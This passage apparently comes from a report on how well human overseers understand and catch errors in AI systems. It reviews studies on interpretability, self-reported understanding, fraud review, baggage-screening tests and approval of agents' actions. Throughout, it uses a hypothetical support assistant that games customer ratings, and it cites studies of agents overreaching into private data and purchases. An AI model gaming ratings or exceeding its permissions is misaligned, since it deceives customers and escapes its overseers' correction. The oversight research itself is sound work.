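A person's confidence is the number of their four predictions for which they chose "very likely" over "somewhat likely". All three differences were large and statistically significant, so a company that chose between these explanations by asking people how well they understood would have chosen correctly.

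Self-reports were less informative about individuals. Felt understanding and confidence together accounted for 24% of the variation in test scores. Some of that comes from the difference between the two groups, since people who saw ranges scored higher on every measure. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes suggests that the group difference alone could account for up to about 14% of the variation. The rest would come from people within each group having some idea of how well they were doing, though not enough for self-reports to replace a test.

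Self-report probably worked here partly because people could tell what they were missing. Many of those who saw exact values had to guess whether an application was "close" enough to them, and they probably knew they were guessing. They also rated their understanding after working through 12 questions, with an explanation in front of them each time. Kölmel and colleagues' students also rated theirs after exploring a model, but that study had little or no real difference to detect.

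An overseer who has the wrong objective in mind doesn't feel this kind of gap. Someone who believes the support assistant works to solve problems has a prediction for every chat, including the one about the bad wiring. Self-report can reveal that an overseer lacks information, but it is much less likely to reveal a mistaken belief that always gives them an answer.

### Whether feedback helps

In Chromik and colleagues' study, people felt less sure of their understanding after seeing their results, and the size of the drop depended on how many questions they had got right. Most participants also said the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding (85% of those with a moderator and 69% of those without). But the researchers didn't give them a second test, so nobody knows whether they became better at telling their right predictions from their wrong ones.

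The type of feedback probably matters. Maier and colleagues told some learners how much help they had been requesting from the AI and what this meant for their skills, but not which of their answers were wrong. These learners asked for complete answers less often and did better on the later test, but they were not significantly better at judging their own performance.

Some evidence also suggests that confidence doesn't transfer well from one task to another. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), advice from an AI made people more confident about the task they had just done but not about other tasks, where they may have relied on existing beliefs about their own ability. An overseer's general claim to understand the assistant could similarly reflect the overseer's self-image more than last week's mistakes.

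Even accurate feedback can mislead if it comes from the wrong cases. The earlier overseer, who has the wrong goal in mind but predicts 95 of 100 chats correctly, would be perfectly calibrated by saying "95% sure" every time, with a Brier score of 0.0475. On the five chats where the two goals lead to different behavior, the score would be 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. Daily feedback from the ordinary queue would mostly reinforce this overseer's confidence.

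The overseer may also explain away the five failures. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified picture from contrary evidence. For example, the overseer could argue that every restarted line was an honest misdiagnosis.

A tester can make it harder for overseers to overrate their understanding by first having them write down what the assistant is optimizing. The overseer then names a chat in which that objective and a rival would lead to different replies, and states a probability for each reply. The tester runs the chat several times and shows the overseer the results. No study described here has tried this whole procedure, but it combines the two things that lowered inflated ratings in Chromik and colleagues' experiments, and its feedback comes from chats that would reveal a wrong belief about the objective.

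## Does predicting a model well help people catch its mistakes?

In a series of large experiments on apartment prices, the people who best predicted what a model would do were no better at catching its mistakes, and seeing how the model worked made people worse at catching them. Suppose a support agent whose job is to stop an AI assistant's bad refunds does well on a forward-prediction test that included no bad refunds. That score doesn't show that the agent would catch one.

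### Pricing apartments with a model's help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, and registered their hypotheses before each one. People estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a model that used this formula (in dollars):

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

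Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some people had this two-fact model and others had one that used all eight. In each case, half saw the formula and half saw only the resulting price. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed among the four groups with a model.

In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then priced 12 new ones. For each of these, they

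1. guessed what price the model would give,
2. saw the model's price, and
3. gave their own estimate of the real price.

The first step is a forward-prediction test and the third is the decision the model is supposed to help with, so the experiment measured both in the same people.

The last two apartments were unusual. Apartment 11 had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at about $1.5 million, compared with $816,000 for the same space with one bathroom. An invented apartment has no true price, but few buyers would pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a small flat.

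### Better predictions, worse corrections

The second experiment repeated the first with prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people. The table shows the main results of both. The paper reports $t$ statistics, and for groups of size $n_1$ and $n_2$ these convert roughly into standard deviations:

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

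| What people did | Groups compared | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the model's price | Two facts with formula, against the other three displays | 0.88 ± 0.15 better | 0.98 ± 0.19 better |
| Followed the model on ordinary apartments | Two facts with formula, against eight facts without | 0.06 ± 0.17 apart | 0.06 ± 0.23 apart |
| Corrected the model on apartment 12 | Formula visible, against formula hidden | 0.19 ± 0.12 worse | 0.34 ± 0.16 worse |

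Seeing the simple formula greatly improved people's predictions of the model's output. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the formula would predict the model better than a random person from the other groups about 73% of the time. But seeing it didn't lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

On apartment 12, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. This effect was much smaller than the effect on prediction, but it appeared in both experiments. According to a later version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, people who saw the simple formula in the first experiment priced the apartment at $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's price.

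For apartment 11, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price, but it made their own estimates less accurate. The model was badly wrong about this apartment, and people who had it shared in the mistake. The group with no model priced the apartment more accurately than everyone else, by about half a standard deviation. On ordinary apartments, where the model was roughly right, people got most of its benefit, and having it improved their estimates by about twice that much.

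### Why seeing the formula might hurt

On ordinary apartments in the first experiment, people who saw a formula moved slightly further from the model's price than those who didn't. This counts against one possible explanation, that people trust a model more when they can see how it works, because more trust should have made them follow the model more closely everywhere.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload instead. A screen full of numbers about the model may distract people from the apartment itself, so they don't notice that it has three bathrooms. By overload they mean demands on visual attention, not on memory.

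The researchers also suspect that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, played a role. People gave their own estimate of the price while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who could see the simple formula had guessed accurately, so for apartment 12 they had a figure near $1.5 million in front of them. Those who couldn't see it wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they had guessed lower, and that lower figure may have helped them price the apartment.

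In the third experiment, people priced all 12 apartments before they learned there was a model. They then saw its prices and could revise their own. This time, the groups with and without a visible formula corrected apartment 12 about equally well (a gap of 0.01 standard deviations, give or take 0.14). The researchers think people who had already priced an apartment were more likely to have noticed its layout.

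That is plausible, but the third experiment also gave people three practice apartments instead of ten and didn't ask them to guess the model's price. Any of these changes could have closed the gap, because people weren't randomly assigned to the first or third experiment's procedure.

The fourth experiment was a better test. It used only the two-fact model and removed that source of anchoring by not asking participants to guess the model's price. Half the participants saw a red message beside each unusual apartment, pointing out its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to consider it. The table shows how much worse people corrected the model when they could see its formula, again in standard deviations.

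| Apartment | No message | With message |
|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms in 726 square feet | 0.37 ± 0.20 | 0.00 ± 0.20 |
| Three bathrooms in 350 square feet | 0.35 ± 0.20 | 0.16 ± 0.20 |

Without the message, the gap was as large as before, so anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and roughly halved for the smaller one. By a rough calculation from these figures, chance could explain the change for the smaller apartment but not for the larger one. The message also improved people's corrections overall, by about a third of a standard deviation for each apartment.

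People who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst of the four groups at predicting the model, worse even than people who saw no formula. This also fits overload, but it is weaker support than the effect of the message, because adding up eight terms is hard even for someone paying full attention.

### Understanding or attention

The message contained no information about the model, and everyone could already see the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms on their screen. So when it helped, it did so by getting people to look at the apartment's details and think about them. People who saw the simple formula also knew enough about the model to predict the price it would give. Their main problem was that they didn't look closely enough at the apartment, and knowing the model better wouldn't have fixed that.

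The message included a request to act on the layout, and some people may have lowered their price just to comply. But both groups received this request, so compliance doesn't easily explain why the gap between them closed for the larger apartment.

Seeing the formula helped the researchers find ways to make the model fail, even though it didn't help people who were working through one apartment after another. The researchers saw that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they designed the unusual apartments with too many bathrooms in a small space. They point out that this would have been harder with a hidden model.

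The same could happen at the internet company. An engineer who knows that the support assistant works toward ratings can use that knowledge to write the chat about the bad wiring. A support agent who also knows this may still approve the restart, because it is the fortieth chat of the day and nothing draws attention to the three earlier restarts.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases, having them make their own estimate first, and hiding the model's details until someone asks for them. The second suggestion would be easy to try with support agents, who could write down the remedy they think is right before seeing the assistant's. Warnings would be harder to get right. Any program with data on enough flats could flag a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms as unusual, but a customer with a dropped connection looks like hundreds of others. The company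 would have to know in advance to look for repeated restarts.

The participants were also laypeople paid a flat fee, so they had no financial incentive to be accurate. Experienced support agents might examine each case more carefully, or less carefully if they have already approved hundreds of similar ones.

### Learning where a model fails

Other studies taught people something different about a model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish a model's decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one answer from those that get another, from its error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. If $h(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$ and $y(x)$ is the right answer, the error boundary is the edge of the region where

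$$h(x) \neq y(x).$$

Their participants played a game in which objects of various shapes, colours and sizes moved along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin said whether each one was defective. People could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. If $p$ is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting is worthwhile on average when

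$$4p - 16(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.8.$$

The researchers randomized the rule for what counted as defective, so people couldn't learn to inspect the objects themselves. The only way to earn much was to learn where Marvin failed. For one participant, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. They first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, but kept losing money on small blue ones. They learned to distrust it on those too, then made another mistake on a red one. After about 45 rounds, they worked out that colour didn't matter, and from then on made the best choice every time.

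Participants in general also moved closer to the best possible choices as they played. How well they did depended on the shape of the error boundary:

- They did better when one rule described all of Marvin's errors, such as "red and square", than when they needed two, such as "red and square, or small and circle".
- They generally did worse when the objects had more features to consider.
- When Marvin made errors only inside a certain region, but not always, people still improved with practice. When it also made occasional errors elsewhere, they barely improved, and only about half chose the best action.

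The last result may be partly due to the payoffs. In that version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the region and 15% of the time outside it. Accepting an answer outside the region therefore earned an average of

$$0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1 \text{ cent},$$

compared with 4 cents when all the errors were inside. People who gave up on Marvin and computed every answer lost little by doing so, and had less reason to find the pattern.

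The study was also small, with 25 people in each condition. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of the people they removed may have tried and failed to learn the boundary, so the results probably make learning look easier than it was.

Even so, the game shows that learning where a model fails can help people decide when to rely on it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a similar benefit in a combat game. The researchers gave AI players hidden weaknesses, such as failing whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the AI had an odd number of marines. A failing AI stopped attacking and walked toward the enemy. People who understood the weakness chose better when to switch the AI on. They could also work around it, for example by first luring enemies out of that corner.

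Both games gave people quick, accurate feedback, which the support agent usually lacks. Marvin's mistakes cost money immediately. The customer with bad wiring gives five stars, but the line fails again an hour later, when another agent may be on duty. To learn where the assistant fails, the agent would need to see what happened after each chat closed.

People's knowledge of a model's errors can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier work in which a more accurate update to an AI could make people and the AI perform worse together, because the new version made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one. So when the product manager approves a new version of the assistant, some of what the support agents have learned may no longer apply.

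### Teaching people how a system works

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested whether explaining how a system works helps people correct it. Over five days, 62 people used an internet radio station that chose songs for them, and adjusted its choices. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on how to use the station. About half had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it determined that two artists were similar and where the words describing them came from. Someone who knew this might realise that a specific word like "Merseybeat" would steer the station better than "oldies".

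Six multiple-choice questions tested whether people knew which adjustment would have a given effect. For each question, $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $k_i$ runs from 1 to 4 depending on how many of the other options the person could rule out:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} c_i k_i.$$

Scores could therefore range from −24 to 24, and a confident mistake cost more than a hesitant one.

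The people who had the longer tutorial scored significantly higher both straight afterwards and five days later. Using the station didn't significantly improve either group's average score, but it made the people who had the shorter tutorial more confident that they understood it. Their average rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the 5.3 among those who had learned how it worked.

Neither the longer tutorial nor people's final scores made a significant difference to how satisfied they were with their playlists. But people whose scores improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, and they spent less time on it. They may also have been more satisfied, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.053$).

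These relationships were weak. Improvement explained about 7% of the variation in whether people thought the effort worthwhile and 6% of the variation in satisfaction. The causation could also run the other way, since people who were enjoying the station might have paid more attention to how it responded.

Kulesza and colleagues argue against this reading. Among people who had the longer tutorial, those whose understanding improved more also made more adjustments (a correlation of 0.39), but the correlation was only 0.01 among the others. If making adjustments were enough to improve people's understanding, they say, it should have done so in both groups. But with only about 30 people in each group, a difference this large between the correlations could easily be due to chance. The study therefore provides some evidence, though not strong evidence, that understanding a system helps people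 correct it.

A more recent experiment found that the same kind of teaching can backfire. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that suggested the next sentence. Half watched a short video on how to use the assistant, and half watched a longer one that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers put spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions.

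People who watched the longer video understood the assistant better. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted the opposite. In their pilot study of eight people, flawed suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked, compared with 22% for the others. Because the two studies conflict, it is too early to say that teaching people how an assistant works generally does harm.

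The longer video might not have helped because it explained how the assistant continued a sentence, and the researchers had introduced the mistakes themselves. Knowing how the assistant worked therefore gave no clue about where the mistakes would appear. Everyone noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, but catching them took careful reading. Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who watched the longer video may have trusted the assistant too much, or may have focused on the suggestions' content and overlooked the spelling. The second possibility resembles what seems to have happened with the apartments.

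But they also cite a study in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than drivers who only knew how to operate it. This result fits the same explanation if the unsafe behaviour followed from the logic the drivers had learned.

### Predicting outputs and predicting errors

*Mental model* can therefore refer to different kinds of knowledge. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, calls its use "conceptually fragmented". People in the apartment experiments learned what the model would say, while people in the assembly-line game learned when it would be wrong. Either kind of knowledge is possible without the other. A person could predict that the model would say $1.5 million and think that price reasonable. The person who learned that Marvin misjudged small circles knew it would be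 wrong about the next one, but not whether it would call that circle defective.

A person who knows a model's output also needs an independent idea of the right answer to tell whether the output is wrong. This is why forward prediction may add so little when someone approves outputs one at a time. For example, a support agent reviewing a proposed refund can see it on the screen without predicting it, but still needs to know whether the customer should get one.

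Prediction is useful when there is no output to look at yet. The product manager has to decide about chats that haven't happened, and the engineer has to choose which chats to test. But they also need to know which predicted replies would be wrong. Someone might correctly predict that the assistant will restart the line and add a credit, but approve the new version because they mistake that for good service.

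To judge an objective, an overseer therefore needs to know when the output will be wrong. An objective is unacceptable because pursuing it leads to bad results in some cases, and an overseer who can't identify those cases has no grounds for rejecting it. A list of past errors isn't enough, because knowing that the assistant mishandles recurring faults doesn't help an overseer identify errors in a new kind of chat, such as the one about when an outage will end.

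An overseer who knows the objective can predict the assistant's errors, which occur in chats where the reply that earns the most stars isn't the one that solves the problem. To test for this knowledge, a tester could show overseers new kinds of chat, without the assistant's replies, and ask in which ones it will fail the customer. Overseers who think the assistant is bad at diagnosis will pick the chats about complicated faults, while those who think it works toward ratings will also pick simple chats where the honest answer is unwelcome, such as the one about the outage. The tester then runs the assistant on the chats and calculates hit and false-alarm rates, as in a planted-flaw test.

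## Do test results carry over to the overseer's real work?

Overseers who are asked in a test which chats the assistant will get wrong have to think about the assistant. Nobody asks a support agent this at work, where the agent has a queue of refunds to get through and decides how much attention each one deserves. The agent could therefore do well on the test and badly at the job, even if the test covers the right knowledge.

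### One AI and two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, checked this by using the same simulated AI for a prediction test and for a real decision. People saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and the AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. It misjudged a quarter of the plates. It explained its judgments for half of the plates by showing four photographs of plates it had classed as similar, and for the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognized.

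Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people to predict the AI's decisions from the true fat content and the AI's explanation. They analysed 183, leaving out those who failed simple questions such as what colour the sky is. They recruited another 113 people to judge the fat content themselves and analysed 102, of whom 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

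The table gives percentages for the two kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trusted it more | 58 | 42 |
| Predicting the AI: preferred it | 62 | 38 |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64 | 64 |
| Deciding: trusted it more | 35 | 65 |
| Deciding: preferred it | 37 | 63 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78 | 81 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63 | 48 |

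People who had to predict the AI's output trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who had to make the decision themselves trusted and preferred ingredient lists. But this second group overruled the AI's errors more often when they saw similar plates. A company that chose an explanation by asking them which they preferred would have picked the one that led them to miss more errors.

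People predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation, and about equally well even when the explanations were wrong (40% and 41%). Overall accuracy on the decisions was also about the same. Since the AI was right three quarters of the time, the figures in the table work out at 74% for similar plates and 73% for ingredient lists. The prediction test missed only the 15-point difference on the AI's errors. So the study shows that a prediction test can miss a difference that matters to an overseer, but not that people predict better with the worse explanation.

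The 15-point difference comes from 65 people, each of whom saw about three AI errors with each kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the two tasks differed in more than the question. For example, only the predictors knew how much fat was on the plate.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI from it, but can just glance at it when making a decision. In a further study, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as the predictors had. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, a support agent may work more carefully when a tester sits beside them and asks for a running commentary than when they work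 alone.

### Fraud analysts on their own cases

The decisions about plates of food were real but not part of anyone's job, whereas Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations with professionals doing their usual work. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this kind of test application-grounded. At a large online shop, a model gives every order a fraud risk score. The shop's system approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts review those in between. Three of these analysts reviewed past orders whose outcome the shop already knew. They first saw only the details of each order, then also the risk score, and finally also an explanation of the score from LIME, SHAP or a similar method called TreeInterpreter.

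Half of the orders in this study were fraudulent, and the analysts had to approve or reject each one. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, brought back the same three analysts for a more realistic version. Fraud made up 15% of the orders, as it does in practice among those that analysts review, and analysts could pass a doubtful order to a senior colleague. The researchers also scored decisions by the money they cost. By their estimates, blocking a genuine $100 order costs the shop $80 on average, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. A genuine order that goes through is worth four times its price, because the customer may come back. The score is the share of the possible revenue that mistakes lose:

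$$\text{loss} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{genuine orders blocked} + 3 \times \text{frauds approved}}{4 \times \text{all genuine orders}},$$

with every quantity in dollars. The table compares the two studies.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 (%) | Seconds per order, 2022 | Loss, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 9.5 |
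| Details and score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 51.3 | 8.9 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 11.6 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 67.3 | 9.7 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 10.0 |

The money score matters because accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. Someone who approved every order in the 2022 study would stop no fraud but still be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If fraudulent and genuine orders are worth the same on average, this person would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

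The realistic conditions clearly changed the result for the risk score, which lowered the analysts' accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by about six in the second. The result for explanations changed less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They describe the first study as finding a statistically significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported in that study that no explanation produced a significant gain over the score alone. The second study found no gain either, and the explanations made analysts slower.

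The explanations also made the analysts more confident. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and between 27% and 36% with explanations. Analysts did about as well with fake explanations that cited random or irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address. They rated these explanations as poor but didn't pass more orders to a senior colleague when they saw them.

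Only three analysts took part, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the differences. The second study also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Neither study included a prediction test, so they don't show whether an analyst who understood the model better would have stopped more fraud.

### Better groups and better people

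Most of these experiments compare groups or conditions, such as people given different kinds of explanation. The internet company instead wants to know whether it can rely on a particular agent who scored well.

Suppose a training course raises agents' average score on a prediction test from 60% to 80%, and the share of bad refunds they stop from 30% to 40%. These averages don't show that better predictors stop more bad refunds, because the course may have separately taught agents how the assistant behaves and how to read a customer's account history. Among agents who took the course, the best predictors might stop no more bad refunds than the worst. Similarly, in the apartment-price experiments, seeing the formula improved people's predictions and worsened their corrections, but this doesn't show that the better predictors among those who saw it made worse corrections.

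To find out whether test results carry over to the job, a tester has to give the same people both the test and the job, then check whether those who do better on one also do better on the other. Researchers have done this for airport security. *XRIndex* describes a short test meant to help recruit baggage screeners, and people's scores on it were related to how well they distinguished X-ray images with threats from those without.

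Even when a relationship exists, noisy tests can hide it. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people and not from luck. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between two abilities, and the tests of them have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, then on average

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

Suppose understanding the assistant and stopping bad refunds have a true correlation of 0.6, which is strong. If the test of understanding has a reliability of 0.5 and the count of stopped refunds has a reliability of 0.4, the tester will see a correlation of about

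$$0.6 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.27.$$

This effect is called attenuation. A study would need about 20 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, but about 107 to detect one of 0.27. Many of the studies described so far had fewer than 107 people in each group.

Longer tests help because luck averages out. If both tests were four times as long, their reliabilities would rise to about 0.80 and 0.73, and the observed correlation would rise to about 0.46. The count of stopped refunds is harder to extend because bad refunds are rare and each agent sees only a few. Attenuation doesn't mean that every weak observed correlation reflects a strong true one, and if the observed correlation is close to zero, the true one may be as well.

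### Stopping the work to ask questions

One way to make a test more like the job is to give it during the job. Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, in the 1980s to test whether pilots knew what was going on around them.

1. The operator works in a simulator.
2. At a moment the operator can't predict, the simulation freezes and the displays go blank.
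3. The operator answers questions about what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.
4. The tester compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation.

The support agent's screen might go blank partway through a practice chat. The tester would then ask how many times the assistant has restarted this customer's line, why it wants to do so again, and what will happen if the agent approves. An agent who has stopped reading the chats can't answer the first question, even if they did well on last month's test.

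The tester can answer the first question from the chat record and the third from the simulation. Answering the second requires knowing the assistant's objective, which the tester still has to establish. The questions can also change how people work, since an agent who expects to be asked about restarts will start counting them. Varying the questions and freezing the screen only occasionally helps reduce this effect.

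The alternative is to ask operators how aware they feel. In *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020), Endsley combined studies that had measured awareness both objectively and by self-rating, and found that operators' ratings were a poor guide to what they knew. Researchers have found the same about people's ratings of how well they understand AI.

### False threats among real bags

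Airports test baggage screeners while they work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how the scanner's software inserts recorded images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of ordinary bags. The screener treats the bag like any other and then gets feedback. Airports use the results to measure screeners' performance, and the false threats also make up for the rarity of real ones.

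People are more likely to miss targets that are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected fewer targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They also raised fewer false alarms and decided sooner that nothing was there. This is mostly because people need stronger evidence before raising an alarm when targets are rare. According to *XRIndex*, their ability to tell threats from harmless items (d-prime) doesn't seem to fall. But eye-tracking shows that they also look at fewer objects in each image, so some threats go unseen.

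A test where half the items are flawed can therefore measure an overseer's ability fairly well and still greatly overstate the share of flaws they will catch at work. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold alone cut the reviewer's hit rate from 80% to 17%.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the airport method for people who approve AI agents' actions. A company would slip known-bad outputs into the approval queue and count how many the overseers catch. It could also replay old cases once reviewers have had enough time to work out the right answers.

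Planting cases more often gives the company quicker results and keeps agents alert, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. Measuring a catch rate to within ten percentage points takes up to about 96 planted cases. If each agent gets one a day, a team of 20 would handle that many in a week, but a single agent would take between four and five months, and the assistant might change in that time.

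### People reviewing AI agents

In a large test of this kind, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one of the coding agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

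The test had no harmless commands for comparison, but if the testers refused those at the 3% rate of ordinary users, their d-prime (a measure of how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones) was about 0.8 overall and 0.2 late in a session. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support a switch to automated review, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a real user would have to be several times as careful as these testers to catch most dangerous commands.

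People did much better when bad actions were common and the agent described them in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People asked to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of these and about 6% of the necessary actions, which gives a d-prime of about 1.8.

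They may have been right to let some of the actions through. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many users would welcome that call. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68%.

A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 20 points less. They had mostly chosen "ask me", and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. All the groups reported a strong sense of control.

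*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that take more work to find. Thirty-six people each worked on six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions. People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

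People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost one point more thorough on the task where they caught it. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than those who gave themselves low ones. A manager could reasonably use such ratings to spot days when an agent was careless, but not to identify the most careful agent.

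The study also shows that giving each person two chances to catch a defect reveals little about that person's ability. The published totals imply that six people caught both defects, 16 caught one and 13 caught neither, leaving out one person who didn't finish. If everyone had been equally good, chance alone would have produced about five, 18 and 12. People probably do differ in ability, since those with better Python skills caught more defects (a correlation of 0.34). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. But if anyone used these results to test whether understanding predicts good oversight, the noise in individual scores would make any relationship look much weaker than it is.

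A visible failure may make people more careful. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that a planted error might keep an overseer alert only briefly.

Better displays don't necessarily help overseers catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged whether a web-searching agent had answered questions correctly. A new interface listed what each question required and what the agent had assumed. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came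 entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. With the new interface, their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

Supervision sometimes works well. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent that operated websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, although they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

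None of these experiments tested whether the reviewers knew what the agent was optimizing, so they can't show whether that knowledge would have helped. All of them were also simulations of some kind. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. Missing records make real oversight harder to study. Only 20% of the developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a user who keeps approving may be tired rather than content, so approvals alone are ambiguous.

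### What European law expects overseers to understand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
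- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The list doesn't mention the system's objective. One could argue that overseers must understand the objective if it leads to bad results in some cases, because that makes it a limitation. But one could also read the requirement as covering only a list of known weaknesses. The support assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so the internet company could ignore Article 14.

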